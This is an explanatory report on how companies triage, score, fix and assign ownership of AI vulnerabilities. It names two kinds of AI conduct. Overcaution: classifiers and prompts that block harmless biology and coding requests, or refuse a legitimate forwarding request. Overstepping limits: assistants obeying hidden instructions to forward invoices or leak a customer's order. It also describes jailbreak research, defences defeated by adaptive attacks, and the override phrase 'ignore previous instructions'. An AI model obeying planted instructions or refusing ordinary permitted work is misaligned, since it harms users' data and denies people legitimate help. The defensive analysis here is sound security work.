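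An early test took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this open-ended bounty, in which 495 hackers evaluated OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Under the plan that Cattell and colleagues published beforehand, participants would receive detailed model cards and use Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, to prepare statistically valid reports. The vendor would respond to each report, and independent experts would settle disputes.

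A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the submissions. It paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to say more about its intended use, abilities or hazards, and it decided what to change. An accepted report therefore led to a correction in the documentation, and the model itself could stay the same. That is sensible when users would act differently if they knew about a weakness, but it does little to protect other people from a user who exploits it. OLMo is an open model that anyone can download, so participants and judges could test the same fixed version, which made the exercise easier in this respect than much commercial triage.

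### Severity under CVSS, Microsoft's rules and Google's

An analyst could easily give the email attack a CVSS score, because it works over the internet, the attacker needs no account, and it exposes confidential data. But the base score doesn't include a success rate. The nearest metric is attack complexity, which in version 3.1 can only be low or high, so an injection that works 5% of the time may get the same score as one that works 95% of the time.

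Jailbreaks fit much less well, because the base score measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may expose no private data, alter no records and leave the chatbot online, in which case it scores zero on a strict reading.

Microsoft and Google also give most weight to damage done to other people's data and accounts. Microsoft's bounty rules, as Cattell and colleagues described them in 2024, exclude prompt injections unless they reach privileged information belonging to other users, and Google's rules make much the same distinction. Both companies would probably take the email attack seriously. Their criteria use more context than a CVSS base score does, because they consider whose data an attack exposes. But the criteria don't help much in ranking two jailbreaks that produce dangerous information,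 because the companies mostly send such reports elsewhere.

The consequences of a jailbreak also depend on where the model is running. The newsletter Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that can act autonomously on a company's production systems. A model provider can rate the jailbreak technique in general, but only the deployer knows what its system can read and do. According to the newsletter, most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances, and the same will probably happen with jailbreak scores.

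The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. It covers data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as manipulation of models, and it focuses first on agents. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes it as the most natural scale for scoring jailbreaks too, but the newsletter's author is a founding member of the project.

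### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The first two of the scale's four axes describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

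| Axis | What it measures | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 for no gain; 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
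| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full marks if it is already public; 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns knowledge of how to handle language models. A jailbreak might require a very experienced prompter and still give a professional hacker new capabilities. Unreliable output lowers the capability score, because an attacker who has to pick the one working exploit out of twenty is still supplying much of the expertise.

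The analyst scores capability gain first. If it is zero, she rates the jailbreak CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational") and stops. Otherwise she adds the four scores, and the total determines the band: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

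Reviewers may raise the calculated severity level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, they might raise it because the output is particularly dangerous, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, because no mitigation will be available soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

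Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. It let attackers run their own code on a target, and *Log4shell*, a study of the bug and its consequences for web security, notes that it received the maximum CVSS score of 10. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, so the analyst would have gone on to score the other axes. If the technique had worked only on that vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, which could have left the total modest. Reviewers could then have raised the level, since Log4Shell was the kind of discovery that the first reason covers.

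Today, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero. Scoring would stop there and the result would be CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing on both dates. The vulnerability's CVSS base score is still 10 because, as CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* explains, base metrics measure a severity that stays constant over time. CVSS rates the bug in the logging software, while CJS rates the way of getting a model to find it.

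A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to work on first, since there is little point in an emergency response to a jailbreak that gives attackers what they already have. But if several companies' models can all be jailbroken into giving the same dangerous help, each company can argue, perhaps correctly, that its jailbreak adds little because the others exist, and the help would still be available from all of them.

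Adding the scores also means that a public jailbreak that gives slight help with many tasks could outrank a little-known one that gives expert help with a few. Raising the level can correct this, but only if a reviewer notices. The discoverability score can also become outdated. It is low while a trusted reporter keeps a technique secret, but if someone then posts the technique online, the analyst has to rate it again.

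The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic describes it as an early draft. In November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The proposed system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the CJS axes.

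### Should developers grade their own jailbreaks?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often using criteria that the reporter cannot see. A jailbreak that one company rates as top severity might barely interest another. They also argue that developers have a reason to underrate severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a successful universal jailbreak undermines that claim.

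Companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, but there is little evidence that they do. Gleave's experience of developers disputing his organisation's findings shows that they disagree with outside testers, but not who was right. To test whether companies understate severity, independent experts would have to grade a set of reports without seeing the developers' grades, and then compare the two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no such comparison. Outside testers also have an incentive to overstate severity, since a severe finding brings them more attention and sometimes more money.

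Conventional software vendors also rate their own bugs, and some dispute the ratings that others assign. The public CVSS formula protects the reporter, because anyone who understands the invoice bug can calculate its score and challenge the vendor's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar public rubric for jailbreaks, detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to determine whether a submission counts as high severity.

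The CJS scale is a step in that direction, and the rule against lowering a calculated level removes one opportunity to play down a report. But most of the judgement goes into the axis scores, and the rule does not apply to those. If a developer scores capability gain at zero, the process ends, whatever the other three scores would have been. An outsider who wanted to challenge that zero would need to see the model's output and know which existing tools the developer had used for comparison. Publishing that output could be dangerous, particularly for biological weapons.

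The best argument for independent appeals is that an outside expert can examine the evidence in confidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the expert grade a disputed report against the public rubric. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics, so overruling experts unusually often would damage its reputation. The panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would have more power, since it could recognise a flaw without the vendor's agreement. But it would mainly decide whether a report was valid, and a developer may accept that a jailbreak works while disputing how much it matters.

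Both plans need experts whom the developer and the reporter trust, and to whom the developer will show sensitive material. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have a third-party clearinghouse do the grading, using one rubric for every developer. Resilient Cyber also calls for an outside organisation to maintain the rubric, and warns of each lab and regulator inventing its own. A scale from the Frontier Model Forum could make grades more consistent, but the companies being graded would still control it.

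### Assigning the report

Once the analyst has rated the severity, she has to send the email report to a team that can act on it, and her tests can help her choose which one. If the assistant obeys the hidden text only when the product includes the contents of attachments, the team that prepares text for the model can probably do something about it. If the assistant can send mail to a new address without asking the user, the product team could add a confirmation step. If a classifier missed an instruction it should have caught, its maintainers need the examples. If the same email works on the bare model in several other products, the model provider needs the report too.

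More than one of these may be true, so the analyst passes on the severity rating and the whole test record, which includes the model version, the settings, the original email, the variants that worked and those that failed, and how many of the attempts succeeded. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping such test cases and rerunning them periodically, because a later model version may bring back a problem that an earlier one had solved.

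## What can a fix consist of, and how is it tested?

The team that receives the email report can try several ways to stop the assistant from forwarding invoices, but few would count as fixes in conventional software. According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a conventional fix means removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system. No single line of code makes a language model follow instructions in an email, so the team will probably have to combine mitigations until the remaining risk is low enough for someone to accept.

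The main options are below. The times are rough, and they assume that the company can already test and release changes without much delay.

| Repair | What it could mean for the email assistant | Time to ship |
|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Strip invisible text from emails before the model reads them | Hours to days |
| System prompt change | Tell the model not to follow instructions it finds in emails | Minutes to hours |
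| New or retrained classifier | Train a separate model to spot such instructions | A day to several weeks |
| Further model training | Train the model itself to ignore them | Weeks to months |
| Reduced permissions or redesign | Require the user's approval before mail goes to a new address | Hours for a setting, months for a redesign |
| Rollback | Return to an earlier version of the model | Minutes to hours, if the old version is still available |
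| Withdrawal | Switch off the assistant, or just its ability to send mail | Minutes |

### Code patches and system prompts

Some AI flaws come from ordinary code, such as a missing access check on the pharmacy's website, and a patch removes them completely. Stripping white text from emails also uses ordinary code, and a quick test will show whether it works. But it blocks only one route to the model. The same instruction could arrive in an image caption or in plain black text at the bottom of a long email. The patch might also delete something the user needs, such as a newsletter's white lettering on a dark background.

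The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company sends to the model with every conversation. Changing it is the fastest way to change a model's behavior, so companies sometimes do this while they work on a more durable fix. When tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed room for improvement in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with the problems by editing the Claude.ai system prompt, and planned to address them when training future models.

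A system prompt protects only the product that contains it, so a provider that fixes a jailbreak in its own app's prompt does not protect deployers who write their own. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The model may also fail to follow the new instruction, or follow it too broadly. For example, if a manager emails "please send this to accounts" and the user asks the assistant to do so, an assistant told to ignore instructions in emails might refuse.

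### Classifiers and the safety margin

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the company blocks everything above a chosen threshold. After a report, engineers can lower the threshold, which takes minutes but also blocks more harmless requests. They can also train the classifier on new examples, which takes longer but can reduce both the harmful content it misses and the harmless content it blocks.

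Anthropic sets the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block plainly dangerous work, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits. The classifiers allow many low-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but also block a large fraction of them to make it less likely that a high-risk request gets through.

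The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a trick makes any request look slightly safer to the classifier than it is. If the threshold is right at the edge of the dangerous requests, the trick lets some of them through, but if it is well below that edge, the trick may only release a request that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts every jailbreak of the model reported by the end of June in this minor category. A margin does little against a universal jailbreak, which gets dangerous requests through despite it.

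The margin also affects people with legitimate work. The new classifier that Anthropic trained in about two weeks after the Amazon report flags more harmless coding requests than the previous one. In biology, the company used an extreme margin at launch and blocked almost every question, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, making new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so the model still isn't usable for professional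 drug development.

### Further training, rollback and withdrawal

Developers can also train the model on examples of an attack paired with the response they want. The improvement reaches everyone who uses the new version, including deployers with no classifier. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports a test of this on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of easy tasks, one round of training cut the success rate of prompt injections from 4.24% to 0.91% and raised the share of users' tasks that the model completed while under attack from 25% to 32%. A second stage brought successful injections down to zero, but task completion fell back to 28%.

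Training changes the whole model, so it can disturb behaviour unrelated to the report. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in the company's programming tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more harmless ones, and it was slightly easier to manipulate with a harmful system prompt. A newer version can also be worse at something that earlier versions did well. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

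Rollback is useful when an update introduced the flaw. If the assistant began obeying instructions hidden in white text only after last Tuesday's model change, restoring the previous version will probably stop it. Rollback also brings back any flaws the update had fixed, and a deployer can do it only while the provider still offers the old model. It won't stop most jailbreaks, because they exploit weaknesses that earlier versions share.

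Withdrawing a product is the only option that reliably stops the behaviour, but everyone loses access to the product, as happened with Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. A company can often withdraw only part of a product. For example, the team could disable forwarding in the email assistant and keep summarising available.

None of these options reaches copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't recall the old one, and someone running a copy can leave out the classifier or train the refusals away. The invoicing company had a similar problem with version 4.3 because it couldn't update its customers' servers, but those customers were the people at risk, so they had a reason to install the patch. A business that runs an open model in an email assistant has the same reason to update, but someone using one to write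 malware does not. The developer's only good chance to prevent that misuse was before release.

### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection. Suppose the invoicing software lets customers search by company name, and builds its database command by pasting in whatever the customer types. A customer who types SQL, the language of database commands, can make the database run it. The repair is a *parameterised query*. The developer gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before the customer's text goes into the blank, so nothing the customer types can become part of the command.

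Language models have no equivalent of the blank. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an analysis by NCSC technical director David C that the NCSC published in December 2025, explains why. A database distinguishes commands from data, whereas a model only predicts what comes next in a single run of text. Developers can train it to prioritise instructions from the company, mark the email as data or try to detect attacks, but these methods all impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

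The methods still make attacks fail more often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't give a security team a guarantee, because nothing in the model rules out a successful injection the way a parameterised query rules out a successful SQL attack. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest defence, because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

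### What limiting permissions achieves

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. If designers can't prevent this, they should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to all the model's tools, and reduce that.

David C takes one simple rule from a discussion between two software developers: while a model is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can email the user but can't search her inbox or forward her invoices, so the part of the assistant that reads a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search or forward them either. If the product needs to do both, its designers can split the reading and the acting between separate parts, or put ordinary code between the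 model and its tools to check each action against fixed rules. The model may still follow the white text and try to forward the invoices, but the code blocks the action.

Most of these checks run inside the application, at the point where the model asks to use a tool. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes putting them in the operating system instead. A hijacked agent has to start a program or open a network connection to carry out an attacker's instruction, however the instruction is worded, and the operating system can block that step.

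Early results are good, though mostly against fixed sets of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these systems. The developers of one, Progent, had reported that its rules cut successful injections on a standard benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a different, fairly weak model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then designed an attack specifically against Progent's defences, and it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, so a more persistent attacker might still get through.

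Restrictions leave some harm possible. An injected instruction can still make the assistant write a false summary, since that involves no forbidden action. Most of the systems that Narisetty and colleagues review are better at blocking actions than at preventing leaks, since information can escape through permitted channels. The rules also depend on correctly labelling who wrote what, and the labels fail when a user pastes a stranger's text into her own request. Restrictions may also make the product less useful. Another system, CaMeL, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and needed nearly three times as much text processing. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

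### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

Limiting a chatbot's permissions does little to stop a jailbreak that gets it to explain something dangerous, because the answer itself is harmful. A classifier can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and experimental evidence supports this.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested six known jailbreak techniques on three language models, each guarded by a classifier that screened incoming requests. For each technique, the researchers gave the defence one successful example. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it, asking for different harmful things in the same style, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless requests. The success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell more than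 240-fold. For altered versions that the classifier had not seen, such as a technique with an added layer of encoding, it fell more than 15-fold. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the imitations, and about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Peng and colleagues note that this helps only after someone notices the jailbreak, and that a block the next day comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause great harm. They add that attackers who know how the method works may be able to design around it.

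Later systems tried to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags requests that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It usually reached its best performance on a new attack after two small updates, though the hardest attack took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on misinformation written in ordinary prose. Because the wording didn't look unusual, the system never flagged the misinformation or learned from it.

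Ming and colleagues describe a system in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company where some of them work. Staff confirm that a new threat is real and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small classifier. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours. By hand it took 40 to 90, and the team could handle three or four new threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the automated system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data, and it went back to the staff after two failed rounds. The system handles only single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

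This is good evidence that a company can often block a known technique within days, but not that anyone can quickly build a model that resists the next one. Peng and colleagues point to computer vision, where a decade of work on deliberately misleading images produced what one leading researcher called "limited progress". That supports Google's argument that the general problem needs long-term work.

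### Testing a fix that works only some of the time

Repeating the original attack once was enough to test the fix for the invoice bug. But if the email attack used to work about half the time, it could easily fail once after the fix by chance.

The analyst can also use the formula that helped her reproduce the attack to put an upper limit on its success rate. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so if she sees no successes in *n* attempts, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty attempts without a success show only that the rate is below about 10%. She needs 300 to get below 1%, and 3,000 to get below 0.1%. If one attempt succeeds, she needs about 475 in total to support the 1% figure.

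A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The confirmation step for new addresses is therefore worth adding even after the classifier passes its test.

The same rule applies to published results. According to The Decoder, no injection succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%.

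Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The likely explanation is that some attacks had a good chance and others almost none. An average of 1% might likewise mean that one kind of email in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. Once somebody finds and shares the kind that works, attackers can succeed far more often than the average suggests.

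So 300 copies of the original email are a poor test. The analyst should include the variants she found during triage, but withhold some from the people building the fix so they can't tune it to the test. She should also test the finished product, since the same model can behave very differently in another setting. VentureBeat reports that an injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

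Even a varied set of old attacks can't show how well a fix will hold up once attackers respond to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which the attacker learns from each failure while an ordinary defence stays the same. The 3/*n* rule covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who knows about the new classifier will look for a different kind of attack.

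The best available test is to pay skilled people to attack the repaired system and measure how much effort they need to break it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. In about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But even this kind of test can miss flaws. In the bounty for an earlier version of the system, testers also found no jailbreak that fully worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the bounty later found universal ones using automated tools and a lot of effort.

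### Counting what a fix blocks by mistake

A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests can still block mostly harmless ones if harmful requests are rare. Out of 10 million harmless requests, it blocks 10,000. If there are also 1,000 harmful requests and it catches 950 of them, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Anyone reviewing blocked requests by hand will then spend most of their time on mistakes.

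Small differences in the rate therefore matter a lot. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations. The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested a year later refused 0.05% of real traffic, and some of what it refused may have been harmful. It uses little compute because it runs a very light check on everything and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger classifier.

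Averages over all traffic can hide the damage when a fix ruins the product for a few people. Biologists are a tiny share of Fable 5's users, but at launch nearly all their questions about biology went to a weaker model. The team fixing the email assistant should measure how often it still completes ordinary tasks, especially those that resemble the attack, such as forwarding an invoice because the user asked. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one injection detector on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that the share of users' tasks completed under attack fell from about 61% to 32%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised it to 70%.

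### Regression tests and closing the ticket

Before release, the team also reruns the test cases it kept from earlier repairs. These *regression tests* are standard practice in software. For a model, they have to measure rates, so the team must decide in advance how much worse a result it will tolerate.

Sangfor's system scores each new classifier out of 100 on a measure that drops when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system starts again with fresh training data. If it scores between 90 and 95, the system tries another round of training. Every version is trained from the same starting model, so staff can discard a bad one and return to the last. However, the system compares each version only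 with the one before, so the score on an old threat could fall by four points several times in a row. That didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, but also comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent it.

A ticket for an ordinary bug can close when the patch ships and the old attack fails. For the email assistant, a reasonable standard would be that at least 300 attacks, using the original email and variants the builders had not seen, have all failed, and that someone who knows how the fix works has spent a fixed amount of time trying to beat it. The rate of wrongly blocked requests and the regression results should be within limits set beforehand, and the fix should be live in every version and access route where the attack worked. The record should state the remaining success rate, who accepted it, and what would reopen the ticket. A new variant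 of the attack should reopen it, as should a change of model by the provider, because the 300 attempts tested only the old model.

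## Who owns the fix?

In conventional software, the team that owns the faulty code usually has to fix it. The email attack can't be traced to a particular piece of code. Several teams can make it rarer or less harmful, and each can give a good reason why another team should act first.

### Teams inside one company

Suppose the company selling the email assistant also trained the model, so it can make every possible repair itself. Product engineers control the code around the model, including what text it receives, which tools it can use and when it must ask the user, and they usually write the system prompt. The model training team can make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions, but only in its next release. A safeguards team runs the classifiers and looks for misuse. Security staff, including the PSIRT, receive the report and publish advisories, but they may lack the authority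 to change the model or the classifiers. Policy and legal staff decide what the model should refuse, which can determine whether a reported answer is a flaw. They also work out whom the company has to notify, but they don't change any software.

Each of these teams could give a correct reason why the fix isn't theirs, while the assistant keeps forwarding invoices. The PSIRT finds no break-in, since the assistant used its own access to the mailbox, and passes the report to the training team. The training team replies that prompt injection is a known weakness of language models and that the next model is two months away. The safeguards team built its classifiers to catch requests for dangerous information, and a request to forward invoices isn't one. The product engineers point out that their code correctly carried out the model's instructions.

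A repair may also cause problems for people outside the team that makes it. If the safeguards team lowers a classifier's threshold, the product team gets the complaints from customers whose harmless requests are now blocked. If the product team makes users confirm each new address, fewer people may use the feature, and the manager who must approve the change may be judged on usage.

Outsiders can't easily see how often reports get lost this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave relied on personal contacts, which may be a sign of it but could also reflect understaffing. Even ordinary bugs can be hard to route, as an NVIDIA speaker explained at a July forum (CVE Program, 2026, forum notes).

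### Fixing, accepting and restricting

A company can prevent much of this by giving out three kinds of authority before a report arrives.

The fix owner is responsible for getting the flaw fixed but doesn't have to make every repair herself. For the email attack, she might ask the product team for a confirmation step, the safeguards team for a new classifier and the training team for better behaviour in the next model, and track all three tasks on one ticket. She needs enough authority to get time from teams that don't report to her, because someone who can only send reminders doesn't really own the fix.

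Someone other than the fix owner should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because a fix owner who could do so alone could close any difficult ticket that way. For the email attack, accepting the risk means agreeing that the assistant can stay on sale even though one attack in a hundred may still work. The person who decides should be senior enough to answer for the harm if it happens, and the acceptance should have an expiry date, because the model and the attacks will change.

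The company also needs a person who can switch off forwarding, or the whole assistant, without first getting the other two to agree. She may have to act before anyone knows the cause. In a ten-person company, the founder may both accept risks and withdraw products, but her choice between the two is still worth recording.

The right division depends on the company, but a reasonable starting point would be:

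| Type of flaw | Fix owner | Other teams with work to do | May accept the remaining risk | May restrict the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check in the product's code | Product engineering | Security | Head of product, if security agrees | Security lead on duty |
| Prompt injection that exposes data or triggers actions | Product engineering | Safeguards, training, security | Head of security | Security lead on duty |
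| Jailbreak that gives dangerous help | Safeguards | Training, policy | Executive responsible for misuse | Head of safeguards |
| Harmful advice to ordinary users | Product engineering | Policy, training | Head of product, if policy agrees | Head of policy |
| Model repeats personal data from its training | Model training | Legal, safeguards | Executive responsible for privacy | Head of legal |

Prompt injection goes to product engineering because limits on the assistant's actions work no matter how the attacker words the email. A dangerous jailbreak goes to the safeguards team because a classifier is usually the quickest useful repair, even if the training team later develops a better fix.

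A deployer that buys its model has no training team and may have no safeguards team. Its fix owner has to rely on another company for the repairs those teams would make, and that company has its own priorities and many other customers.

### One flaw across three companies

Suppose a garden furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. One firm supplies the model, and another supplies the connector, the software that lets the model read the shop's mailbox and look up orders. A stranger emails to ask about delivery times and adds, in white text, an instruction to look up order 5518 and include the details in the reply. The assistant's reply answers his question but also includes another customer's name, address and purchases.

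The shop can act fastest. It can switch off order lookups within minutes, or have an employee approve each reply. A better long-term repair would let the assistant look up only the orders of the email's sender, after checking the sender's identity. This applies David C's rule about limiting a model's privileges. But if the connector opens the order database with a single key that covers every customer, the connector firm has to add the limit. That firm could also strip out text that a human reader wouldn't see.

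The model provider can train its model to ignore such instructions more often, or screen for them, and either would help thousands of other businesses. But the provider cannot know that order 5518 belongs to someone else. Its fix would make the leak less likely. A limit on lookups would stop this leak even if the model obeyed the email.

The shop should therefore keep its ticket open until the lookups are safe, even if the connector firm writes the code. The customer gave her address to the shop and has probably never heard of the other two companies. If the shop closes its ticket once it has forwarded the report, nobody is answerable to her. The connector firm also needs an owner for the missing limit, and the provider needs one for the model's tendency to obey.

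Each company also has information that the others need. The shop should send both suppliers the original email, the time, the versions and the number of attempts that succeeded, after removing customers' details. The connector firm also needs the record of which lookups the model requested, and the provider needs the full text the model received. The connector firm should then warn its other customers, since every shop using the same key has the same problem, and tell them what to switch off until a new version is ready. The provider should tell the shop whether it reproduced the behaviour and whether it plans a change. Even if it plans none, the answer is useful because the shop then knows to rely on its own limits. The shop has to tell the affected customer and perhaps a regulator, depending on where it operates.

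The CVE Program's rules cover a small part of this exchange. A supplier with the authority to assign CVE identifiers must notify a component's maker when it learns of a vulnerability in that component. If the maker has the same authority, the supplier must let it decide first whether to assign an identifier. The shop almost certainly lacks this authority, so the rule doesn't bind it, and it has to rely mostly on its contracts.

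Those contracts should name a security contact at each company and set a deadline for a first reply. They should specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and who can see them after an incident. The provider should promise notice before it changes the model, because a change can invalidate the shop's testing, and the connector firm should promise to pass on flaws that other customers report. The shop also needs permission to test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to elicit harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and a shop that repeats the attack 300 times to check a repair might worry about losing its account. Finally, the contracts should specify who can cut off the connector in an emergency and who pays for notifying customers.

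A small shop will either accept a large model provider's standard terms on these points or buy elsewhere. The most valuable thing it can keep is a way to turn off order lookups without the provider's help.

### When a vendor calls the behaviour intended

The connector firm might reply that its product worked as designed, since it looked up an order when the model sent a request. Piao and colleagues found in their policy study that vendors do give this kind of answer.

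A larger dispute in 2026 concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and databases. In one mode, called STDIO, an application starts a connector on its own machine by running a command. Researchers at OX Security found products in which an outsider could influence that command and make the machine run code of their choosing. They told ITPro (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*) that they had run commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. This is closer to an ordinary software flaw than to a jailbreak, but it raises the same question of whether the maker of a shared component or each of its users should protect against it.

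OX repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the protocol. Anthropic declined, describing the behaviour as "expected", and didn't object when OX said it would publish. OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, and its research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, for products including LiteLLM, LangFlow and Windsurf.

OX argues that one change to the protocol would have protected millions of users at once. Tom's Hardware explains that the design is part of the official development kits, so every developer who uses them is exposed by default. Fixing products one at a time protects only the users of products that somebody has checked.

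Anthropic has given little public explanation. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX says Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and thinks developers are responsible for cleaning up input, but the only word Anthropic itself put on the record is "expected". The security page of the Model Context Protocol gives a fuller explanation. In STDIO mode, the application and the connector may have the same privileges on the machine, so the development kits aren't designed to protect one from the other, and the project lists attacks between them among its intentional behaviours. On this view, STDIO is meant to start programs, and the fault lies in any application that lets a stranger choose which program to start.

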